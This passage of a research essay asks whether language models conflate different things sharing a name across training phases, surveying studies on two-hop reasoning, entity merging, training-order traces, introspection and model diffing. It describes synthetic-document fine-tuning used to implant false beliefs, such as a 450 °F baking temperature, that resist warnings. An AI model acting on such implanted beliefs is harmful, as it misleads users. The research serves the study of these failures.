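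These experiments mostly change one isolated sentence at a time, whereas a real training phase contains many documents that bear on the same fact. Synthetic document fine-tuning is closer to that. A developer has a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that take a claim for granted, and then trains the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B for 24 false claims, one at a time, using 40,000 generated documents per claim and as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the real figure is about 350 °F.

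The researchers tested whether a model would use the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. For example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. The models generally reasoned from the false claim, and most kept defending it when a second model argued against it for four turns. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. One model was taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the mistake in a passage stating that law, it correctly pointed to the law.

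A later training phase can put a claim into a model's reasoning while the older knowledge remains available for other purposes. This result is the best evidence so far that two phases can leave incompatible material in one model and that the wording of a request can decide which part the model uses. It isn't evidence of two contents, since both laws are about gravity.

### Joining two facts without writing anything down

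To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to recall whom Russ married and then where that person was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the spouse the bridge. In an equivocation, the name of the bridge ("Codex" in Anna's case) would stand for one thing in the first step and another in the second.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024, revised 2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether models can answer two-hop questions about facts they learned separately. They invented 693 chains of a person, a spouse and a birthplace, so that no model could have seen the answers before. They fine-tuned four models on these chains, including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. For 450 chains, the training included the two-hop question with its answer, to teach the skill. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts, each in 30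 wordings.

The models learned the facts almost perfectly. They answered the new two-hop questions well when they could reason step by step in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers called this failure the two-hop curse. Because a model processes text layer by layer and must find the bridge before it can look up facts about it, they tried training the first fact into earlier layers than the second. That didn't help, and neither did training a middle layer to represent the bridge.

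Models did combine the facts without writing out their reasoning when both appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. The authors suggest that the same-document case might work because, if Russ, his wife and her birthplace always appear together, the model can learn to go straight from Russ to the city.

Only the last experiment required a model to join a fine-tuned fact to a fact from pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and then asked for the creator or release year of her favorite language, which the model had to know already. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the old one about 65% of the time. When it answered immediately, it got about 20% of the two-hop questions right, which is well above chance but low for a model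 that usually knew both facts.

A model that answers at once seems able to join facts from a later phase to facts from pretraining, but not facts from two separate small fine-tunings. Balesni and colleagues found this difference surprising and didn't explain it. Two newer papers suggest that it matters whether the bridge has already appeared in combined facts during training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that a model could recall single facts 97% of the time and still fail at two-hop questions. Training on questions that combine facts helped only with people who had already appeared in such combinations during pretraining. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial corpus and tested models on questions whose bridge appeared in no two-hop training example.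 A standard model answered almost none of them. They designed new models that could answer nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answers. When they trained these models on every token, as developers normally do, the accuracy rose and then fell.

In the Scala experiment, the bridge was a real thing that people had written about in many contexts, whereas Russ's wife was invented. If this difference matters, a model is most likely to join facts from different phases at once when a well-known name connects them. "Codex" is such a name, but that of John Henderson, a client of a small law firm, probably isn't.

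Models can struggle to join facts in one step even when the prompt contains all of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly pretrained models of up to 8 billion weights, which had read up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Only the largest standard models did better than guessing, with about 50% correct against a third by chance, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

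### Saying the new fact and reasoning from the old

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied what happens when fine-tuning changes a fact a model already knew. In his illustration, Lena Hart becomes a citizen of Japan. The fine-tuned model answers "Japan" when asked for her country, but when asked who is the head of state of her country, it names the head of state of her old country.

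He asked each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights 213 questions of this kind. The models answered 51% to 54% correctly when the questions were about chains they knew from pretraining. After fine-tuning had replaced the first fact in each chain, they answered 30% correctly, although they could state the new fact at least 97% of the time. Many of the wrong answers gave the bridge, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a person.

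Shi then examined the models' internal representations. A model turns a phrase like "the country she is a citizen of" into a representation of the country, mostly in its middle layers, and uses that to look up the head of state. In one model, Shi compared this representation with those of the new and old countries. It was closer to the new country's in 23% of the questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. Fine-tuning had mostly trained the model to output the new word near the end of its computation. When Shi replaced the faulty representation with the model's own representation of the right country, that model's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from at most 28% to about 54%.

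The failure therefore comes from how fine-tuning usually stores a fact. Shi proposed a different training method, which pulls the representation towards the new country. With this method, the three models answered 62% to 71% correctly, which was better than they had done with their own knowledge. His models are small, and larger ones may handle ordinary fine-tuning better, but the result is a reason not to treat the curse as a permanent limit. If training methods improve, models will join facts across phases more often, and they could also more often join facts about two different things that share a name.

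The model's mistake about Lena Hart is like the Finland and NATO case, where a fact goes out of date. It isn't an equivocation, because she is one person and "Japan" is one country. But what the model says about the subject here differs from what it reasons with. If the same thing happened with a reused name, a model might describe the new Codex correctly and still reason from facts about the old one.

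### Reasoning in writing

All of this applies to answers given without written reasoning, which removes most of the difficulty. Balesni and colleagues also found that the leading models they tested did better on facts about real people and things when they reasoned step by step, though they add that the gap may be shrinking as models grow.

Written reasoning works because the model writes down the entity that links the two facts. Once it has written that Russ is married to Hay, it can use her name to recall where she was born. This was safe in the experiments, where every name referred to one thing. Writing the entity down makes joining reliable, but it passes on only a name, which is less safe when the name is reused. If a model writes that Anna's team uses Codex and then recalls what it knows about Codex, the second recall starts from a name that could refer to either of two things. The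 surrounding sentences may still point to the right one, and a model that has kept its facts about the two separate may pick it up.

People who extract facts from models have already met this problem. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a system that builds a database by asking a language model about one subject after another. Asked about "Munich", the model could list facts about the city or about a 2005 film, so the system adds a short description of the subject to every request. This works for someone who already knows that the name refers to both the city and the film.

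*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined models' internal representations of mentions of different things that share a name, and concluded that training on text alone can give these mentions separate representations that largely match the real distinctions. Of these studies, this one comes closest to cohabitation, because the two contents would belong to different subjects. But it covered only English, and the measured degree of mixing depends partly on which names the researchers include. The results also don't show whether the representations would stay separate if one of the subjects first appeared in a later phase.

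### One name, several people

*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Edwards and Binns, 2024) mentions a libel suit over AI-generated text that attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to a technology expert with the same name, Jeffrey Battle. We can't tell from this case alone whether the facts came together in the model's weights or in web pages supplied with the question.

In the controlled tests, the facts came from supplied documents. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) used 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by several people (4.6 on average). For each name, a search program found five passages, often about more than one of those people, and a model wrote a biography from them. Llama-13b-chat, for instance, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936, which is true of a swimmer, and died in 1970, which is true of an American football coach.

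Human annotators read 100 biographies from each of three models and counted the people a reader would think the text was about, and the people it actually drew on:

| Model | People a reader would see | People the text drew on | True of someone with the name | True of the person described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 1.3 | 1.7 | 91.9% | 83.2% |
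| Llama-13b-chat | 1.0 | 1.7 | 94.8% | 78.4% |

The last two columns give the share of statements that were true by each standard. For Llama, they differ by about 16 statements in every 100, which were true of someone with the right name but false of the person the biography seemed to describe. When Chiang and Lee scored all 500 names automatically, a model five times the size did hardly any better, at 86.4% against 86.0%.

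Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) used questions instead, generating about 36,000 for *AmbigDocs*, each with documents about different people, places or things that share a name. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama2-7b combined the two men, answering that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

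Lee and colleagues call this a merged answer, and consider it the most troubling kind because it misleads. A complete answer, by contrast, gives each person's dates under his own name. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a complete answer to 58% of the questions and Mistral-7B to 43%, about 20 and 10 percentage points more than without the examples. The other answers were not all merged, since a model could also leave someone out or give one right answer without indicating whose it was.

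These figures describe models from 2023, so they don't show what current models do. Newer work has turned to agents. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) sets up tasks in which several people, projects or customer accounts have identical or nearly identical names, and grades the risk by what would happen if the agent picked the wrong one. The highest grade covers mistakes such as deleting or cancelling something that belongs to somebody else.

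A merged biography presents two people's facts as one person's life, but it isn't clear evidence of a fused concept, which would be a merger in what the model has stored. The model had both people in its prompt, often with labels such as "swimmer" in the titles, so it may have distinguished them internally and only written badly. Balesni and colleagues also found that models combine facts more easily when the facts appear in one prompt, as they did in the tests with documents. After two training phases, the model has no titles to check, but it also has no page that puts the two subjects side by side.

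### The experiment nobody seems to have run

It appears that no one has published a study that teaches a model two referents for one name in separate training phases and then tests it with a question that joins them. Among the closest studies, those by Shi and by Slocum and colleagues used separate phases but kept the subject the same, while those by Chiang and Lee and by Lee and colleagues put different subjects in one prompt.

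A small change to the Scala experiment would provide the missing test. Researchers could write documents about a new programming language, also called Scala but with a different creator, and say that Nadia prefers it. After fine-tuning a model on these documents, they would ask who created Nadia's favourite language, sometimes requiring an immediate answer and sometimes allowing written reasoning. A model that answered "Martin Odersky", who created the existing Scala, would have combined Nadia's preference for the new language with a fact about the old one.

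Naming Odersky wouldn't be enough to show equivocation, because a model can guess a famous name. So a second group of models would learn the same facts about a language with a name nobody had used before. If the first group named Odersky much more often than the second, the shared name would be responsible. The researchers would also have to check that the models still knew the old Scala and had learned the new one, by asking who created each and describing the languages well enough to tell them apart. A model that had forgotten the old Scala couldn't equivocate between the two, and one that had never properly learned the new one would just be ignorant of it.

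Even a clear result on how often a model mixes the two histories would leave the philosophical question open, because both sides could accept that result. Those who trace a word's reference to the texts the model learned it from would call a mixed answer an equivocation, and Cappelen and Dever could call it a false belief about one language.

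## Whether a model could notice that it has equivocated

The Scala experiment would show whether a shared name leads a model to join facts about two different things. Peter joins such facts and also can't discover by reflection that he has done so. To ask whether a model is in the same position, we need to decide what would count as reflection and noticing for a model.

### What a model has to go on

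Peter can reflect using his thoughts, memories and ability to reason, but not by asking a chemist. A model answering a question can likewise use its weights, the activations it computes from them, and any reasoning it writes before it answers. A web search, a document added to the prompt, or a user's reply of "No, the other Codex" would be outside evidence. Somebody has to ask the question, but it shouldn't contain clues about what each name stands for.

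Written reasoning counts as internal to the reasoner, because Peter could write out his argument about the two lakes and read it back without learning anything new about the lakes.

It is less clear whether a model's use of stored facts counts as a priori. A model might reject the wrong answer about sunlight and Neptune because it recalls how quickly sunlight reaches the Earth. Strictly speaking, that isn't a priori, since astronomers had to measure the distances. A looser standard would let the model use anything it had already learned in training. The choice of standard rarely matters on Twin Earth, where nothing Peter remembers would help him, but the looser one is more useful here because models may have stored very different facts about the two Codexes.

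In the sense used here, a model notices an equivocation if the difference between the two things affects its output. It might ask which Codex the user means, mention that there are two, or decline to draw the conclusion. If a researcher can read the difference in the activations but it doesn't affect the output, the model has a clue that it doesn't use.

### Time, description and content

Two occurrences of a name can differ in when the model learned the associated facts, in how the texts described the thing, and in what the name refers to. Only the last of these differences produces an equivocation. The table is based on the assumption, shared by most externalists, that a word's reference depends on the texts the model learned it from.

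| Case | Learned in different phases? | Described differently? | Two contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland before and after it joined NATO | Yes | Yes | No |
| The two Codexes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The two divorced builders called John Henderson | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| "Boots" in British and Canadian texts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Benjamin Franklin as a printer and as a scientist | No | Yes | No |

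Nothing inside the model, including the timing and the descriptions, could settle the last column, because models with identical weights can differ in what their words refer to. Suppose developers in two possible worlds train identical models on the law firm's files and the news reports about John Henderson. In one world the files and the reports concern two men, and in the other they concern one man who hired the firm after the newspapers wrote about him. The two models give identical answers. If both answer that there are two John Hendersons, one of them is wrong, and reasoning for longer wouldn't help either model.

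A model can therefore notice an equivocation only through signs that often accompany one, such as a gap in time or conflicting descriptions. Researchers can measure how much information about these signs a model retains.

### A trace of when the model learned something

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for a trace of training order in a model's activations. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and a database of 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a made-up one, such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't draw on what it had already read about these people. They wrote six questions and answers about each person, on topics such as birth date, region and occupation, and used four of them for training. Then they divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, going through each group's questions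 five times.

Afterwards they asked a kind of question that had not come up in training, such as what "sjdhf" means, and recorded the model's activations. They averaged the activations for each group and compared the six averages along the direction found by subtracting the last group's average from the first group's. The averages fell in the order of training, nearly on a straight line. Four runs with different made-up names gave roughly parallel lines, and the researchers suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

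Averages can line up even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart. So the researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something about an input from the model's activations. They trained each probe to distinguish two stages using four-fifths of the people in them, and tested it on the rest. A probe could tell people in the first stage from people in the last more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to distinguish, especially early ones. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models and in Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was about 85%.

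The researchers checked whether the probes were only detecting larger activations or the model's greater confidence about recent material. They matched people from different stages on thirteen such measures, and the probes still did well at most positions in the text.

More training altered the trace without removing it. When the researchers retrained the model on one of the six groups as a seventh stage, that group's average moved to the most recent end of the line, and neighbouring groups sometimes moved with it. Training on a group for fifteen passes instead of five also moved it towards the recent end. Even after thirty passes on all six groups shuffled together, when nothing in the training favoured keeping them separate, probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. The researchers suggest that training may not erase a distinction that does no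 harm.

A probe is the researcher's tool, so its success doesn't show that the model itself can use the trace. To test whether it can, the researchers took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to answer which stage a name came from. On names left out of this fine-tuning, it answered correctly 79.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can report something about its own training history, but the extra training used answers that only the researchers had. Suppose someone told Peter on which planet he had acquired each of thousands of his beliefs, until he could classify the others by some faint difference in how they seemed to him. He could then sort his beliefs by reflection, but the lessons would already have told him that somebody had moved him. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether a model could use the trace without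 such lessons.

Reused names are also a problem. Each name in the main experiments occurred in only one stage. The trace appears to belong to the name more than to any single fact about the person, since the probes detect nothing until the model has read part of the name, and retraining on a group moves that group to the recent end. If so, a name that the fine-tuning documents repeat thousands of times might carry a recent trace wherever it occurs, even in facts from pretraining. The older "Codex" could then lose the trace that marked it as older.

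That is an inference, because the study never used one name for two people, but one side experiment gives it some support. The researchers put every name in both training stages, with different questions in each, and trained probes to tell which stage a question had appeared in. The probes were right only about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared completely after further training on mixed data.

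If the mark did survive, a model could use it to avoid ever combining facts from different phases, which would prevent the mistake about Codex. But this would also rule out good inferences, such as the one from Nadia's preference for Scala to the name of the man who created the language. A difference in time is only a reason to check for equivocation, and the model would need other evidence to tell whether it had occurred.

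### The two Georgias

Descriptions are a better clue, at least when the surrounding text supplies them. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* compares sentences about Georgia the country with sentences about Georgia the American state. In Llama-2 7B, the representations of the two were mixed together before the first layer. By the eighth layer, the model had combined each "Georgia" with information from the words around it, and the two sets were clearly separate.

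How the model represents the name "Codex" depends mostly on the surrounding words. A sentence that mentions assigning a task to Codex and reviewing the result will probably lead to representations suited to the agent. "Codex is one of OpenAI's best-known products" would fit either meaning of the name, so the model would have little context to determine how to represent it.

Even a clear sign of ambiguity in a model's activations may not affect its output. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts whose documents conflict, including documents about different people with the same name. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect these conflicts. For most kinds of conflict the probes scored above 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and shared names were among the conflicts detectable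 in the earliest layers. Yet when the same model summarised documents about people who shared a name, it relied mainly on the first document, which by the paper's measure contributed 69% of the summary, compared with about a third if all had contributed equally.

*Trick or Neat* (2025) also found that probes reliably picked out ambiguous sentences. But most of the models tested struggled to identify the ambiguity when asked, and some tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence.

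A model like this is closer to Faria's man with the glass, who had the information he needed but didn't use it, than to Peter, in whom nothing marks the difference between water and twater. However, Yang and colleagues put the conflicting documents in the same prompt, so the conflict was detectable. A model that learned the facts in two training phases doesn't have them together in its prompt, and they may never be active together until a question requires both.

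### Asking a model about its own states

Asking a model which Codex it had in mind would help only if its answer reflected something inside it. It might not, because models are trained on a great deal of human introspection and can imitate it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by changing a model's activations and checking whether its reports changed too. For example, he recorded the activations that text in capital letters produces and subtracted those that ordinary text produces. He then told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a "thought", and added the difference to its activations while asking whether it detected one. The model reported an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the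 time when Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, and he stresses that they still usually fail.

A second experiment is closer to asking a speaker what she meant. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had intended to write that. The model replied that it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its report of what it had meant depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text. If a model's activations differed between two uses of "Codex", its report of what it meant by each might reflect that difference.

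The reports are much weaker elsewhere. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeats the injection test on an open model with 32 billion weights. When the model was simply asked whether someone had injected a concept, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Better prompting made the effect much larger, which suggests that the information was there but a plain question hardly brought it out.

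Injecting a concept also disturbs the model in a way that learning a second meaning doesn't. An injected concept is unrelated to the conversation, so the model may be able to detect that something is out of place. When the model moves from one Codex to the other because they share a name, each step may look like ordinary recall.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They compared the predictions with measurements in nine evaluations. The twelve model configurations included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without written reasoning. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same model about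 "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at predicting what set them apart from other assistants.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the fine-tuned model partly described how it had behaved before. A model's account of what a word means could go out of date in the same way. Fine-tuning on documents about the new Codex might change how a model uses the name in its reasoning, while its account of what the name means still fits the old product.

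The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence that models have special access to their own states mixed. It cites one study in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour seemed to use internal information that its behaviour alone would not reveal. In another study it cites, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

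*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) asked models what a word meant, which none of these experiments did. Researchers trained models on a new word using examples of answers that fit it, then asked what kinds of answers the word described. One word stood for incorrect answers, and the model's replies conveyed this, even though training had started from the representation of the unrelated word "single". Some of the questions did not get a useful reply.

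A model that has learned two uses of "Codex" might therefore be able to describe both. If it is asked about Codex and lists a code-completion model from 2021 and an agent from 2025, it has noticed the difference because the descriptions differ. But an accurate description isn't always enough to tell two things apart. Peter can describe water accurately, and his description also fits twater. In the case of the two John Hendersons, the same question would produce only one description, and the reply wouldn't show that the name has two referents.

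### Thinking it through in writing

Written reasoning could give a model another chance to notice that it has equivocated. Once the model has written down one fact about Codex from each phase, both are in its context, much like the conflicting documents in Yang and colleagues' prompts. A conflict that was scattered through the weights could become a conflict between two sentences that the model reads. This is a reason for hope, though it depends on whether the model writes both facts in enough detail and whether the conflict then changes its conclusion.

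The evidence on the second condition is discouraging. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which people had classified as ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because of a shared name, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", which could be about several unrelated characters. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60% to 80% of the time, but they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply asked the question, the models usually answered directly more than 95% of the time. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The newest of the ten was GPT-4.1, so more recent models may behave differently.

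Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), models that reason before answering often keep returning to the same interpretation instead of considering others. Models trained to set out the alternatives before answering did better. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar faults in written reasoning about ambiguous Chinese sentences, including missing the ambiguity altogether and settling on one meaning too early. A reused name is likely to cause the same kind of failure, because the first reading that comes to mind makes sense and nothing prompts a search for another.

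In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted facts they might have learned in training, and asked them to reason step by step. One document wrongly described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer who discovered comets, as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the correct facts about him and then wrote that there might be "another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician". Peter never considers that there might be another Pavarotti. If he did, he would be closer to finding his mistake.

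But the model considered a second man only because somebody had shown it a document, which counts as outside evidence. It also didn't do so reliably. In another condition, when told to rely on its own knowledge, it recited the same facts about Seki and concluded that the document was mistaken. Across the study, a model's reasoning was nearly as similar when it gave opposite answers to the same question (0.78) as when it gave the same answer twice (0.82). The similarity for unrelated questions was 0.14. These figures are tentative, because there were only 71 pairs of opposite answers and the study is a preprint by one independent researcher. They suggest that a reader often can't tell from the reasoning why a model chose one reading over the other.

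Asking a model to be suspicious doesn't do much either. Slocum and colleagues told models that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false, and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced agreement with the implanted claims only slightly, except for some of the least plausible ones. The implanted claims also held up in a test where the researchers prompted Qwen3-32B to think for up to thirty steps. Such a warning is outside evidence, and it would help even less against an equivocation, because the model would be looking for a false fact and both facts about Codex are true.

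### What a developer can see

The developer is in a much better position than the model to notice an equivocation, like a chemist with samples from both planets. The developer has the documents from each phase and can search them for names that occur in both. For "Codex", reading a few articles from each set would be enough. For the John Hendersons, the developer could ask the law firm.

Developers can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, a practice called model diffing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow topic. They fed the same unrelated web text to the original and fine-tuned versions and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Translating the differences back into words often revealed the topic. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, the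 words included "Culinary". An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the purpose of each model's fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over thirty times better at identifying specific details.

This shows what a training phase was about, but not whether any word gained a new referent. The trace is also partly due to the narrow data, and mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning documents mostly removed it.

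Crosscoders come closer to comparing concepts. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of components, each corresponding roughly to a concept, that describes the activations of both versions. It can show which components both versions use and which only one uses. If fine-tuning had added a separate concept of the new Codex, we might expect a component that appears only in the fine-tuned version and is active in sentences about the agent.

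This sorting can mistake one concept for two. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that a crosscoder may assign a component to the fine-tuned version alone when the original had the same concept but encoded it with a different combination of components. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the technique to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are smaller. Even a perfect crosscoder would count concepts by what happens inside the network, so it couldn't separate the two John Hendersons if the network represented them as one man.

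Developers can also help a model describe what it learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) presents a method that produced informative reports in every setting the researchers tried and roughly halved the rate of invented reports. But the method needs the fine-tuning data, or data like it, so the developer must supply evidence that the model lacks.

### One name, two people, two stages

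The missing experiment could also test whether a model notices that it has equivocated. The closest existing template is *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which continued a model's pretraining on biographies. Some came in two versions that differed in one detail, such as where the person studied, and the paper traced how the model recalled both details. But both versions described the same person, and the model was trained on all the biographies in one mixed stage.

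The new experiment would give one invented name to two real people. Real people matter, because a name that researchers made up for a fictional character has no person behind it, and externalists would have nothing for it to refer to. Suppose the researchers choose a little-known architect and a little-known swimmer and call them both Marit Olvane. In the first stage, the model learns that Marit Olvane designed a certain library. In the second, it learns that Marit Olvane was born in Lima, which is true of the swimmer but not of the architect. The researchers then ask where the designer of the library was born. They would do this for several hundred names, stating each fact in many wordings, and compare three groups:

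| Group | First stage | Second stage | What the answer "Lima" would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared name | Marit Olvane, the architect | Marit Olvane, the swimmer | A join between two people |
| Separate names | Marit Olvane, the architect | Doro Kessling, the swimmer | A guess, or a muddle with no shared name behind it |
| One person | Marit Olvane, an architect from Lima | Marit Olvane, the same architect | Correct |

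The one-person group is necessary because Balesni and colleagues found that models couldn't join facts from separate small fine-tunings unless they reasoned in writing. If models can't answer correctly even for one person, we could learn nothing from their failure to say "Lima" in the shared-name group. The researchers should therefore ask every question both with and without written reasoning.

As in the Scala experiment, they would also have to check that the model still remembered the first fact after the second stage. When models in O'Neill and colleagues' study lost an earlier fact, 68.8% of their answers gave the newest fact instead. A model that had forgotten the architect might likewise mention the swimmer's details whenever the name came up, which could look as if it had combined the two facts. Asking only who designed the library would catch this.

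In a fresh conversation, the researchers would then ask how many people called Marit Olvane the model could describe. Putting the two kinds of answer together gives these possibilities:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| "Lima" is as common with a shared name as with one person, and the model describes one person | The model joined the facts and nothing it could report gave the mistake away |
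| "Lima" is as common with a shared name as with one person, but the model describes two people | The model could describe the difference but didn't use it in reasoning |
| "Lima" is rare with a shared name and common with one person | Something in the training kept the two people apart |
| "Lima" is rare in all three groups | The model can't join facts from the two stages, so the test is uninformative |
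| "Lima" is as common with separate names as with a shared one | The model was guessing, or mixing people up for some other reason |
| The model describes two people as often in the one-person group as in the shared-name group | It reports two people whenever someone asks, which isn't noticing |

The first result would put the model in Peter's position, as far as its own resources go. The second would make it more like the man with the glass. The third would leave open whether the descriptions or the timing had kept the two people apart. To find out, the researchers could train another model on the same documents shuffled into a single stage. If that model joined the facts, the timing had kept the people apart in the first model, and if it didn't, the descriptions were probably responsible.

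They could also make the descriptions more and more alike, replacing the swimmer with a second architect, then with one of the same age from the same country. The limit is the case in the thought experiment about the two developers, where the documents about two people are word for word what they would have been about one. No model can tell the difference there, so any success would be luck. The useful result is how alike two people can be before the model stops distinguishing them.

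Finally, the researchers should mix ordinary web text into both stages. Narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, and a model that told the two Marit Olvanes apart only because of those traces might not be able to tell apart two people it had learned about from more varied training data.
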